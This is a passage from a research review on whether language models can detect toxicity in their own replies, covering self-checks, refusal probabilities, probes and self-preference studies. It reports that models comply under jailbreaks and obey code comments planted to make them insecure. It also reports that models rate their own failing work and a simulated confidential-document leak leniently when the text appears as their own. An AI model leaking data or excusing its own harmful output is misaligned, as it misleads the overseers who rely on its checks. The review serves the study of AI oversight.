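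The prompt's wording may explain part of the check's effect. The check-first prompt also included the instruction to "think and answer step by step", which could have helped by itself, and it implied that a bad passage was a reason to stop. Without that hint, a model might recognise a passage as hateful and still translate it, because translating hateful text can be legitimate, for example for a moderator or a historian. Chu and colleagues argue that a professional translator would refuse, and cite a translators' code of ethics. If one disagrees, some of the "harmful" translations reflect a different view of the task rather than unused knowledge. The experiment also contained no harmless passages, so it doesn't show how many acceptable translations the check would have blocked.

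Other experiments in the study suggest that models are less likely to notice harm when it is less conspicuous. The researchers built passages from ten segments of about 100 tokens (words or word fragments) each and varied how many were hateful. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful replies was 32 percentage points higher when one segment in ten was hateful than when all of them were. In passages of five segments with a single hateful one, Llama 3's rate reached 80% when the hateful segment was in the middle. A long reply with one demeaning remark has a similar structure, so a model might easily overlook the remark in its own text too, though the study didn't test this.

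Chu and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. They checked 500 examples from a large public preference-tuning dataset and found none resembling a translation task. Models may therefore have learned to refuse harmful tasks without learning to look for harmful content in harmless tasks.

### How both findings can be true

In the check-first experiment, the models almost always acted on their own verdicts because the verdict was part of the text that the model continued. Once a model has written that a passage is hateful, a refusal is a far more plausible continuation than a translation. The models in Ding and colleagues' test did not act on their verdicts because they gave them in a separate call, so the verdict was not in the text from which the model produced its answer.

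The same point can be put in symbols. Let *x* be the request, *v* the verdict and *r* the reply. With separate calls, the model produces *v* from one prompt and draws *r* from

p(r | x)

With the check first, it writes *v* and then draws *r* from

p(r | x, v)

These two distributions need not agree. After training, a model can be almost certain to refuse a request once it has written the verdict "harmful", yet still answer the same request most of the time when it has not written a verdict.

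Consistency between verdict and action therefore doesn't show that a model judges well. A model that wrongly called a harmless passage hateful would presumably refuse to translate it just as reliably. These studies also don't show whether a check-first prompt would work on the 500 disguised requests. The hateful passages were undisguised, whereas a jailbreak inside the same prompt could influence both the verdict and the answer.

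Ding and colleagues also tried a weaker measure on disguised requests, placing a reminder to be responsible before and after the user's message without asking for a verdict. Harmful answers fell from 34% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 81% to 41% for Qwen2.5 7B. So even a general mention of safety leads the models to use some of the knowledge they otherwise leave unused. The reminder can also make a model overcautious. On the safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, Llama's refusals rose from 6% to 26%, though Qwen's rose only from 2% to 4%.

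### Evidence in the first words of a reply

A model that answers a harmful prompt often comes closer to refusing than its answer suggests. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) sampled a hundred replies from Llama 2 to each of a hundred toxic and a hundred benign prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of labelled chatbot prompts. The share of refusals was usually much higher for the toxic prompts, and classifying prompts by this share alone was about 80% accurate.

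Sampling a hundred replies is far too slow for practical use, but a single step of the model's computation contains similar information. Before it writes anything, the model scores every token that could begin its reply, and these scores determine each token's probability. Tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", tend to score higher after a toxic prompt. Suppose a model refuses an ordinary question 0.1% of the time and a toxic one 20% of the time. It still answers the toxic question four times out of five, but the probability of refusal is 200 times higher, which is easy to detect.

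Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the scores of all possible first tokens, using about 5,000 labelled prompts. They then compared it with dedicated moderation tools on new prompts from the same dataset:

| Detector | Toxic prompts caught at 1% false alarms | Toxic prompts caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Llama 2's first-token scores | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| Score of the token "Cannot" alone | 34.0% | 8.3% |
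| Llama Guard | 49.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39.0% | 6.1% |

The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled prompts from the same collection. That training also accounts for most of its success, since the score of a single refusal word did far worse. The model doesn't have this classifier when it writes. The results therefore show that the first-token scores contain the information, but not that the model had in some sense decided the prompt was toxic. "Toxic" is also broad here, since a quarter of the toxic test prompts were jailbreak attempts.

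The main method in *Prefix Probing* gives a better comparison with a model's answers to direct questions. Yang and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to a few typical refusals, such as "I strongly discourage", and a few compliant openings, such as "Sure!". A prompt's harm score is the difference between the two groups' average log-probabilities. They chose the openings using only 30 harmful and 30 harmless examples. They also asked each model directly whether the prompts were safe to answer, and compared the two methods by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. For Qwen2.5 72B, the openings scored 86.1 and the direct question 84.9. Across eight models, the openings scored between 91.5% and 101.5% of what the direct question did.

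The probabilities a model assigns to the first words of its reply carry nearly as much information about whether the prompt is harmful as its explicit verdict does. This is probably the best evidence that the knowledge is available to the model as it writes.

But those probabilities do not always reflect a tendency to refuse. For Qwen3 8B, handwritten openings had an AUROC of 0.30, worse than chance. An automatic search raised this to 0.84, but some of the "compliant" openings it found were odd strings that no one would read as agreement. The method also can't detect toxicity that only develops later in a reply.

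### Encoding toxicity and acting on it

Researchers can also look for toxicity in a model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the text from these numbers. If a probe predicts toxicity well from one layer's numbers, that layer encodes toxicity.

Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, applied probing to more than 20 models. They generated 25 continuations for each of about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the prompts and continuations with Perspective. They then trained probes at every layer to predict these scores, and measured how strongly the layer encoded toxicity by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. Averaged over six base models, the correlation reached 0.83 for the toxicity of the prompt and 0.72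 for the toxicity of the model's own continuation.

Models that encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly tended to write less toxic continuations. For toxic prompts, the correlation across models was −0.89 when the encoding was measured by applying probes to the model's activity during the continuation. Instruction-tuned models encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly than base models, and their worst continuations of toxic prompts were about half as toxic on average (0.33 versus 0.62 on Perspective's scale).

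This suggests that models use what they know, but the same study found the opposite pattern when it compared types of toxicity instead of models. The types that models encoded most strongly were the ones they produced most, with a correlation of up to 0.81. That correlation is based on only six types, such as profanity and threats, and obvious swear words may be easy both to encode and to repeat. Still, we clearly can't tell from the strength of an encoding whether it will make the output more or less toxic.

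To test whether a model's encoding of toxicity affects what it writes, Waldis and colleagues took a base version of OLMo, an open model, and skipped layers 2 to 10 one at a time. The encoding was especially strong in these layers. The worst-case toxicity score of the model's continuations rose by 2.0 points on average, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100, and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. The researchers conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity causes the model to write less toxic text.

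The experiment cannot establish this because skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, including computations unrelated to toxicity, and a damaged model might write more toxic text for other reasons. Skipping layers that encode toxicity weakly would have been a useful comparison. The result also comes from a single base model, so it may not hold for models with safety training.

A model might encode toxicity without avoiding it because it needs to represent the tone of a text to continue it, and hostile text usually continues in a hostile tone. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports signs of this inside a model. It describes training a probe to recognise toxic comments, then searching for the model's own weights that pointed in the same direction as the probe. When active, these weights made toxic words more likely, so the direction that best detected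 toxicity was also involved in producing it.

Training can likewise change what a model writes while leaving its encoding of toxicity in place. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that newly trained probes could still detect toxicity with high accuracy in the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter model that had been trained to be less toxic. The study could not determine whether the training had removed the toxic processing or only kept it out of the output. Waldis and colleagues found that a common form of preference tuning weakened the encoding of toxicity, particularly in the upper layers, but also weakened the encoding of unrelated properties such as input length.

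A successful probe shows only that someone with access to the model's internal activity could detect toxicity. Later layers may not use that information, or they may use it to continue in the same tone. They may also use it to make a refusal more likely, but not likely enough for the model to refuse. The probe would work equally well in all three cases.

*Aligned Probing* also found that instruction tuning strengthened models' encoding of the prompt's toxicity but weakened their encoding of the output's toxicity. The weakening may be partly a statistical effect, because tuned models write less toxic text and correlations tend to shrink when scores vary less. But if the difference is real, a tuned model has less information about the toxicity of the words it is writing than about the toxicity of the words it reads. A separate check, in which the model reads its own reply in a fresh context,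 might then pick up toxicity that was only weakly encoded during writing, but the study did not test this.

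## The case that a model misses in judging what it misses in writing

A separate check can only catch toxicity that the judge recognises. An instruction-tuned model already avoids much of the toxicity it recognises easily, by refusing or by wording its reply differently. The toxic replies it still writes therefore include more of the kinds it doesn't recognise than toxic text in general does. When the same model judges those replies, it will tend to pass them.

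### The selection argument in numbers

Suppose an untuned model writes 1,000 toxic replies, 900 of them openly abusive and 100 subtly demeaning. (The numbers here are invented.) A judge misses 1% of the abusive replies and 40% of the subtle ones, for a total of 49, or 4.9%. Tuning then prevents 99% of the abusive replies and half of the subtle ones, which leaves 9 abusive and 50 subtle. The judge misses about 20 of these 59, so its miss rate is now 34%, although the judge has not changed.

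If *s* is the share of toxic replies that are subtle, then

miss rate = (1 − s) × 1% + s × 40%

Tuning made the model much safer, but it also raised *s* from 10% to 85%.

This makes a large difference to a filter. In Phute and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 missed 2% of their own jailbroken replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 is toxic and the judge misses 2% of those, 1 reply in 50,000 is toxic and gets through. But if the toxic replies that really occur are subtle and the judge misses 40% of them, 1 reply in 2,500 is toxic and gets through. For a chatbot that sends ten million replies a day, that means 4,000 toxic replies a day instead of 200.

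The argument assumes that a model avoids writing what it would recognise as toxic. This assumption fails under jailbreaks, so a judge could catch nearly all of a model's jailbroken replies and still miss many of its ordinary toxic ones. It may also fail in ordinary use. The failures in Grok's public replies on X were mostly obscenity and casual rudeness, which the argument doesn't predict unless Grok's training had made such language acceptable.

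### How much the type of toxicity matters

The example also assumes that the same judge can have very different miss rates on obvious and subtle toxicity. In *Can LLMs Recognize Toxicity?*, Koh, Kim and colleagues (2024) report differences of about this size. Their method, LATTE, gives a language model a definition of toxicity and asks it to reason step by step before scoring a text from 0 to 1. They tested it on two human-labelled datasets. In ParaDetox, toxicity means profanity. In ProsocialDialog, it means remarks in a conversation that call for caution, many of which contain no offensive words.

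| Judge | Toxic texts caught, ParaDetox | Toxic texts caught, ProsocialDialog | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 94.4% | 21.2% | 65.2 |
| GPT-4 with LATTE | 85.6% | 58.8% | 79.7 |
| Llama 2 70B with LATTE | 97.2% | 66.4% | 74.2 |

Llama 2 missed 2.8% of the profanity and 33.6% of the subtler toxic dialogue. Its scores imply that it also flagged about 38% of the acceptable texts, compared with 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had the best overall F1 but still missed 41% of the toxic dialogue.

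Some of those misses may have been reasonable. ProsocialDialog counts a remark as toxic if it is worrying, even if it demeans nobody. One of the study's examples is a person who admits to taking harder drugs to get through a Spanish class.

Removing the definition of toxicity from the prompt worsened detection for almost every combination of model and collection. Rewording the definition in less academic terms led models to catch about eight percentage points less of the toxic dialogue, whereas changing capitals or spacing changed the share caught by less than four. So a judge's misses on subtle material are partly a disagreement about what counts as toxic, and an explicit definition in the prompt can reduce them.

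Koh and colleagues also argue that a model's own leanings make it a worse judge. Before using a model, they tested its awareness (whether it can detect demeaning or biased text) and its neutrality (whether its own answers are aggressive or one-sided). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored similarly on awareness of demeaning text, at 92.8 and 94.4. But on an aggression questionnaire designed for people, GPT-3.5 scored 108, while GPT-4 scored 77, close to the averages of 78 for men and 68 for women. GPT-3.5 was also much worse at judging ParaDetox, scoring 61.2 to GPT-4's 90.8.

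GPT-4 failed the other neutrality test, a political questionnaire on which it leaned towards the libertarian left. It scored 18.0 at judging contentious statements from SQuARe, a Korean dataset of sensitive questions and responses, where guessing would have scored 50. Guessing cannot explain a score that low, so GPT-4 must have applied a different standard from the dataset's. Koh and colleagues also observed one-sided answers when they asked contentious questions. If a model writes a one-sided answer and then judges it balanced, it misses the same bias in both tasks.

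This evidence is only suggestive. GPT-3.5 is generally weaker than GPT-4, so its poor judging may be unrelated to its aggression score. There was no politically neutral model to compare with GPT-4, and GPT-4's disagreement with a Korean dataset could be cultural. A one-sided political answer is also not toxic in the usual sense.

### Implicit toxicity in machine-written text

If tuned models mostly avoid slurs and threats, the toxicity they still write should be largely implicit. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) tested how well detectors handle such text when a chat model writes it. They asked GPT-3.5 for toxic replies that used sarcasm, euphemism and similar devices instead of toxic words. One reply defended child labour in factories as a way to teach children the value of hard work, and Perspective scored it 3% for toxicity. Three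 annotators labelled each reply, and 57% of the replies counted as toxic.

Five detectors then classified the toxic replies. The table compares their miss rates with those on the older ToxiGen dataset:

| Detector | Miss rate, ToxiGen | Miss rate, GPT-3.5's implicit replies |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 72.3% | 96.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.9% | 96.7% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 34.0% | 75.1% |
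| Classifier trained on chatbot conversations | 20.9% | 64.1% |
| text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 9.2% | 58.5% |

In the last row, an instruction-tuned model that missed only 9% of ToxiGen's toxic statements missed 58% of the replies from GPT-3.5. Wen and colleagues' results show that a low miss rate on ToxiGen does not guarantee a low one on a chat model's more carefully worded replies. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* concluded from its ToxiGen results that tuned models are adequate for detecting toxicity.

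Wen and colleagues also report, in passing, how well GPT-3.5 recognised toxicity in its own output. It recognised 68.8% of its own implicitly toxic replies, so it missed 31.2%. Wen and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate. Still, the miss rate is far higher than GPT-3.5's 2% on its own jailbroken replies, most of which were openly harmful.

But this result doesn't show that a model misses the same toxicity when judging as when writing. GPT-3.5 wrote these replies because the researchers had asked for toxicity, not because it had failed to recognise them as toxic. The replies were hard to detect, and GPT-3.5 caught more of its own than text-davinci-003 did (68.8% against 41.5%), although GPT-3.5 was the newer model and the prompts may have differed.

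Newer models have the same weakness. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese texts from a model trained to express hostility indirectly. They missed between 42% and 79% of the texts that an independent check had confirmed as toxic. But they also missed many ordinary toxic posts. Each model's miss rate was 13 to 22 percentage points higher on the indirect texts than its average across five public collections. Much of the weakness therefore does not depend on indirect wording, perhaps because the models' threshold between rude and toxic differed from that of the people who labelled the posts.

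A further-trained version of Qwen3 8B wrote the texts in that study, and the original Qwen3 8B was one of the judges. The original missed 45% of the indirect texts, fewer than GPT-5.4 (67%), Claude (65%) or Gemini (79%). This result gives no evidence that models are especially likely to miss toxicity in text from their own family, although Qwen3's Chinese training may have offset such a weakness.

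Models may miss implicit toxicity because they rely too much on swearing as a cue. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested several models on texts that separated hatefulness from profanity. The models did consistently worse on hateful text without profanity and on harmless text with it. A model that relies on swearing in this way would be badly suited to judging a tuned model's output, because tuning removes swearing more reliably than hostile meaning.

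Requests for implicit toxicity are rare in normal use, so it matters whether models also produce it unasked. Phan, Boyce and colleagues (2025) found in *Same Same but Different* that when a language model rewrites hateful posts to make them acceptable, some rewrites look neutral but keep the hateful meaning. This fits the selection argument well, since a model that rewrites a post until it no longer recognises anything toxic would presumably also judge the result non-toxic. However, the analysis was preliminary and did not test the models as judges of their own rewrites.

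Training can prevent many of the misses. Wen and colleagues trained a small classifier on 4,000 labelled examples of implicitly toxic machine-written replies, and it caught 82% of those written by GPT-3.5, about twice as many as text-davinci-003, a far larger model. Most of the replies therefore contained enough information to identify them as toxic, but the other detectors had not learned to use it.

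### Harm laundering

The selection argument also implies that, as safety training improves over successive generations of models, open toxicity should disappear first and a larger share of what remains should be toxicity that detectors miss. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, argue that something like this has happened. They use "harm laundering" to mean that a safety measure appears to reduce a harm but turns it into a form that the usual metrics cannot detect.

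The researchers collected 450,000 completions from 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Each model completed openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", along with versions about men and about people in general. The researchers then used software to group the texts by topic and found 15 groups about rape. Of these, 14 came from GPT-2 and the earlier GPT-3 models. None came from GPT-4 or GPT-5, so the most explicit harm had disappeared from those models.

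To find out what the toxicity classifiers had missed, Wyer and colleagues looked for completions that a sexism detector flagged but Detoxify scored as clean. People then labelled a sample of 62 such completions without knowing which model had written them:

| Models | Completions about women flagged as sexist but not toxic | Share of the sample that people confirmed as demeaning or stereotyping |
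|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-3 | 29.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5, no system prompt | 0.4% | 8.3% |

(With a system prompt, the detector flagged 29% of GPT-5's completions about women in this way, but Wyer and colleagues excluded these because the detector mistook talk of empowerment for sexism.)

Multiplying the two columns suggests that Detoxify missed real sexism in about 17% of GPT-2's completions about women and 20% of GPT-3's. This confirms that a toxicity classifier can pass much demeaning text. But for GPT-4 and GPT-5 the product is close to zero. If safety training had turned open sexism into covert sexism, people should have confirmed sexism in many of the later completions too, but they confirmed it in almost none.

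The sample can't rule out covert sexism in the newer models. It was small and contained only completions that the sexism detector had flagged, so it left out any demeaning text that both classifiers missed.

Wyer and colleagues see a different kind of harm in GPT-5, which lies in the distribution of its completions, where a disease that mostly affects women appears only in texts about men. When the opening was about men, 1,997 of the completions fell into a group about breast cancer and similar topics, framed as a debate about men's rights and feminism. When it was about women, breast cancer did not come up once in 10,000 completions. Three classifiers scored the 1,997 texts as harmless, and the human labellers flagged none of those in their sample.

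The pattern may have an innocent explanation, because the opening was "Men can", and people do ask whether men can get breast cancer but hardly anyone needs to ask whether women can. Even if the pattern is harmful, no judge that reads one reply at a time could detect it, because no single reply contains the harm. Detecting it would require comparing thousands of replies.

The study's best support for the selection argument comes from GPT-5's refusals. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 refused 11.5% of the openings about women and 0.6% of those about men. It explained 967 of its refusals about women, and in 58% of those explanations it gave gender discrimination as the expected harm. The model was therefore filtering out completions on topics where it recognised a risk of sexism, as the argument describes. But the judges were separate classifiers, and nobody asked the GPT models to judge what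 they had written.

### Agreeing with oneself

A self-check can only catch a mistake if the model rejects as a judge what it accepted as a writer. If a model writes a demeaning remark because it treats the remark as acceptable, and then applies the same standard as a judge, it will approve the remark. Phute and colleagues' self-check worked because the jailbreaks had made the models write text that they rejected as judges.

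*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures how consistent models are between writing and judging. A model is asked to produce something with a given property, then asked in a second call whether the result has it. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then has to solve its own question. If it picks another answer, it has been inconsistent. Other tests ask for a valid example of a concept, or for an answer with a deliberately flawed justification. No one needs to know the right answer, because the tests only compare the model with itself.

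Some agreement would occur by chance, so they correct for it:

consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On a yes-or-no test, where chance agreement is 50%, a model that agrees with itself 90% of the time has a consistency of 0.8. A model has a consistency of 0 if it agrees with itself no more often than chance.

Mancoridis and Hitzig applied 12 consistency tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts from fields such as medicine and finance. Consistency varied a lot with the task, averaging 0.89 across all models for producing a valid example and then accepting it, but only 0.40 for the "none of the above" test. Some of the agreement may come from a general tendency to answer yes, which Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they could not fully separate from real consistency.

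The researchers then compared consistency with correctness by measuring how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. The researchers estimated that a model with a consistency of 0.8 has about 1.6 times the odds of repeating a mistake as a model with a consistency of 0.4.

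That relationship held only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones where it made the most mistakes. With just ten models, some other difference between them, such as how readily they endorse incomplete reasoning, could explain the pattern. Leaving out the one test of that tendency weakened the relationship substantially. The study shows that a consistent model can be unreliable, but not that consistency causes mistakes.

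Mancoridis and Hitzig did not test toxicity, but a similar test would be easy to design. A researcher could ask a model for a reply that is critical but not demeaning, then ask it whether the reply is demeaning. A high score would mean that the model applied one standard in both roles. People would still need to read the replies to judge whether that standard was any good.

### Evidence against fully shared errors

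If writing and judging drew on exactly the same knowledge, a model would misjudge mainly the cases it would have got wrong itself. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 21 tasks, including mathematics, exam questions and creative writing. Eleven models answered the questions and judged answers from three other models. The researchers calculated how strongly a model's success at answering a question correlated with its success at judging another model's answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was correct.

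The relationship between answering correctly and judging correctly was weak. On the three collections reported in detail, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. A model often judged correctly where it had answered wrongly, and vice versa. This is evidence against the strongest version of the blind-spot view, in which a model misses in judging everything it missed in writing.

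It doesn't measure how often a model misses its own errors, because the answers came from other models. A model may notice another model's mistake when it would not have made that mistake itself. Correlations can also be low when there are few failures to compare, as in the simpler mathematics tasks, which the stronger models nearly always solved. The judges were also too lenient, which is the most important kind of error for a filter. Averaged over the tasks, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

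Lin and colleagues also found that giving the judge its own answer as a reference made its errors more like the writer's. The correlations rose by 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. The overlap between the writer's and the judge's errors therefore depends partly on how the check works. A toxicity check that first asked the model how it would have replied might well reintroduce the writer's mistakes.

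*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) had two models judge their own answers to questions about a given passage. On three of four datasets, the models answered more accurately than they judged. A possible explanation lies in their attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. While judging, the models drew on the passage three to five times less than while answering, and they hardly used the answer they were supposed to judge. This is also a problem for the optimistic view, which assumes that judging a finished text is easier than writing one.

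None of these experiments involved toxicity, and a model judging toxicity may err in the opposite direction. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) tested three models on implicit hate speech and found that two of them, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, tended to flag harmless text as hateful. An oversensitive model could catch subtle toxicity that it missed while writing, but it would also raise many false alarms.

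Safety training may also make a model better at recognising toxicity. The invented example at the start assumed that tuning removed the easy cases but left the judge unchanged. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models that had strong safety training to "uncensored" models that had little of it. On a hate speech test that included implicit hate, the safety-trained models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. Learning not to write hate speech evidently had not made the models worse at recognising it.

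A difference of five points is small, though, and may not be due to safety training. In the 2025 preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim put the safety-trained models at 78.7%, so the gap shrank by two-thirds in revision. In the final version, they also caution against crediting safety training alone, because the models differ in other ways. Both groups did badly on irony, one of the main ways to demean someone without using offensive words.

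## Does a model judge its own text more leniently?

A model that doesn't recognise some kind of toxicity will miss it whoever wrote the text. A model that is lenient towards its own text has a different fault. It would flag a remark in someone else's text but passes the same remark in its own. Teaching this model more about toxicity would not help much, but changing the input it is given when it judges might.

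For a self-check, the most important question is whether a model rates the same text as safer when the conversation implies that the model wrote it. This is easy to confuse with whether a model can recognise its own text, or whether it prefers its own text to other models' text. Most of the evidence comes from code, exam questions and the actions of AI agents, and only a little from text that might be toxic.

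### Recognising its own text

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could recognise their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts, then judged whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts. Always answering no would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10% of the time, which is chance level. They named a GPT or Claude model more than 90% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

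Some models may have recognised their own text more often than their answers showed. GPT-5 almost never said that a text was its own, and its reasoning in one case was that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". By contrast, *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work in which the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text in a range of tasks, while the base version did poorly.

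*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined a related question, whether 15 models could tell if a text came from a person or a machine. The newest models were usually right. Models were not systematically better or worse at detecting their own texts than other models' texts.

In a fresh context, a model is usually poor at recognising text it wrote. It could still judge that text more leniently, for instance because the reasoning resembles its own.

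### Preferring its own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others. Much of the research on it goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which models compared summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it tended to prefer them.

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so later studies counted only cases in which the judge's answer was the worse of the two. But a model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

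Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's poor answer with an equally poor one from another model. They then calculated

self-preference = P(votes for own poor answer) − P(votes for another model's poor answer)

If a judge model votes for its own wrong answers 45% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40% of the time, only five percentage points are self-preference. The other 40 are errors it makes regardless of which model wrote the answer.

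Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported also appeared when the judge had no answer of its own to prefer. On the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect even reversed. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47% of the time, but for other models' inferior summaries about 70% of the time. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these labels may contain errors too.)

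Some self-preference remained after the control, often in larger models. When Llama 3.3 70B had answered an exam question wrongly, it chose its own answer 23 percentage points more often than another model's wrong answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality and also found that more capable models were often no less biased.

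It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict makes a model less lenient toward its own text. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that it does, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after applying their control.

### Judging one text at a time

A toxicity check doesn't choose between two replies. It looks at one reply and gives a verdict, which should leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this by giving twelve judges one output at a time with a yes-or-no criterion that a program could also check, such as whether a text contained no commas. They measured leniency as a ratio:

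ratio = share of own failures wrongly passed / share of unrelated models' failures wrongly passed

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On instructions like the one about commas, the judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. The differences were much larger on programming problems, where GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as other models'.

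The selection argument may also help explain this apparently extreme favouritism in code, since GPT-5 would presumably have fixed any bug it recognised. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing outputs that were equally hard to judge, and GPT-5's ratio remained far above 1 in most of these comparisons. However, they measured difficulty by the average performance of all twelve judges, which can't identify bugs that other judges notice but GPT-5 misses.

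On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100, while the Llama judges showed no favouritism. Judges were more likely to favour themselves on criteria describing something a good reply should not contain, as a toxicity criterion does.

The few checks on harmful content found little favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges had no strong tendency to pass more replies from their own model family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge whether the same counselling replies were harmful, and found no sign that either favoured models from its own family. This second result is weak evidence because the check measured how often the two judges agreed, not how lenient each was, and they agreed on only about 60% of the replies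 from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5.

### The same text in a different part of the conversation

So far the judge has received the text in a fresh or nearly fresh context. Many self-checks instead ask a follow-up question in the original conversation. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, prompts the model to judge whether its "previous response" describes harmful behaviour. This presents the text to the model as its own earlier output.

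Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured what this does to its verdict. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and compared three formats:

- In a fresh context, the text arrives inside a user's message, with nothing to suggest that the model wrote it.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes something and rates it within a single reply.
- In the previous-turn format, the model writes something, and the user then asks for a rating in the next message.

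Because the text stays the same, any difference in its rating must come from the format. A model that only rated its own style more favourably would give the text the same rating in all three formats.

The researchers ran own-output tests, in which the model judged text it had written, and fixed-text tests, in which they inserted text by another model or a person into the conversation as though the judge had written it.

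The clearest results come from a test of code correctness. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means that, given a working and a failing patch, GPT-5 ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% when it rated each patch in the same reply that contained it.

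GPT-5's ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made its ranking of the patches worse. A stricter threshold can't fully correct this. If all the ratings had risen equally, the AUROC would not have changed, and a stricter threshold would have fixed the problem.

In another test, the researchers hid comments in the code that told the model to do something insecure, and kept only the patches in which it had obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it. The most extreme changes came from a simulation in which a model could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

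### What causes the leniency

A model's leniency depends on whether the text appears in its own part of the conversation, and telling the model that it wrote the text has little effect. Khullar and colleagues kept the fresh context but attributed an insecure patch to the model itself, to another model or to no one, and the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. This fits what Brown and colleagues found when they told the judges that the text was their own.

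Even there, the effect was usually much weaker if the judge had not written the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but Khullar and colleagues also tested many other pairings, and the largest shifts tended to occur when a model judged its own text. A general tendency to stay consistent with the conversation can't explain this by itself, because it should apply to anything in the model's turn, regardless of who wrote it.

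This leniency is puzzling, since models are bad at recognising their own text in a fresh context. One possible explanation is that the original conversation gives them more evidence that they wrote it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models can distinguish outputs they intended from outputs that someone inserted, by checking whether the text fits their earlier internal activity. That check would work within the original conversation, but not in a new call that contains only the text. Khullar and colleagues did not test whether it causes the leniency.

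Changing how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before rating the risk of insecure code had no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias weakened with more reasoning, perhaps because a long stretch of reasoning makes the earlier text seem less like the model's own.

### Essays and stories

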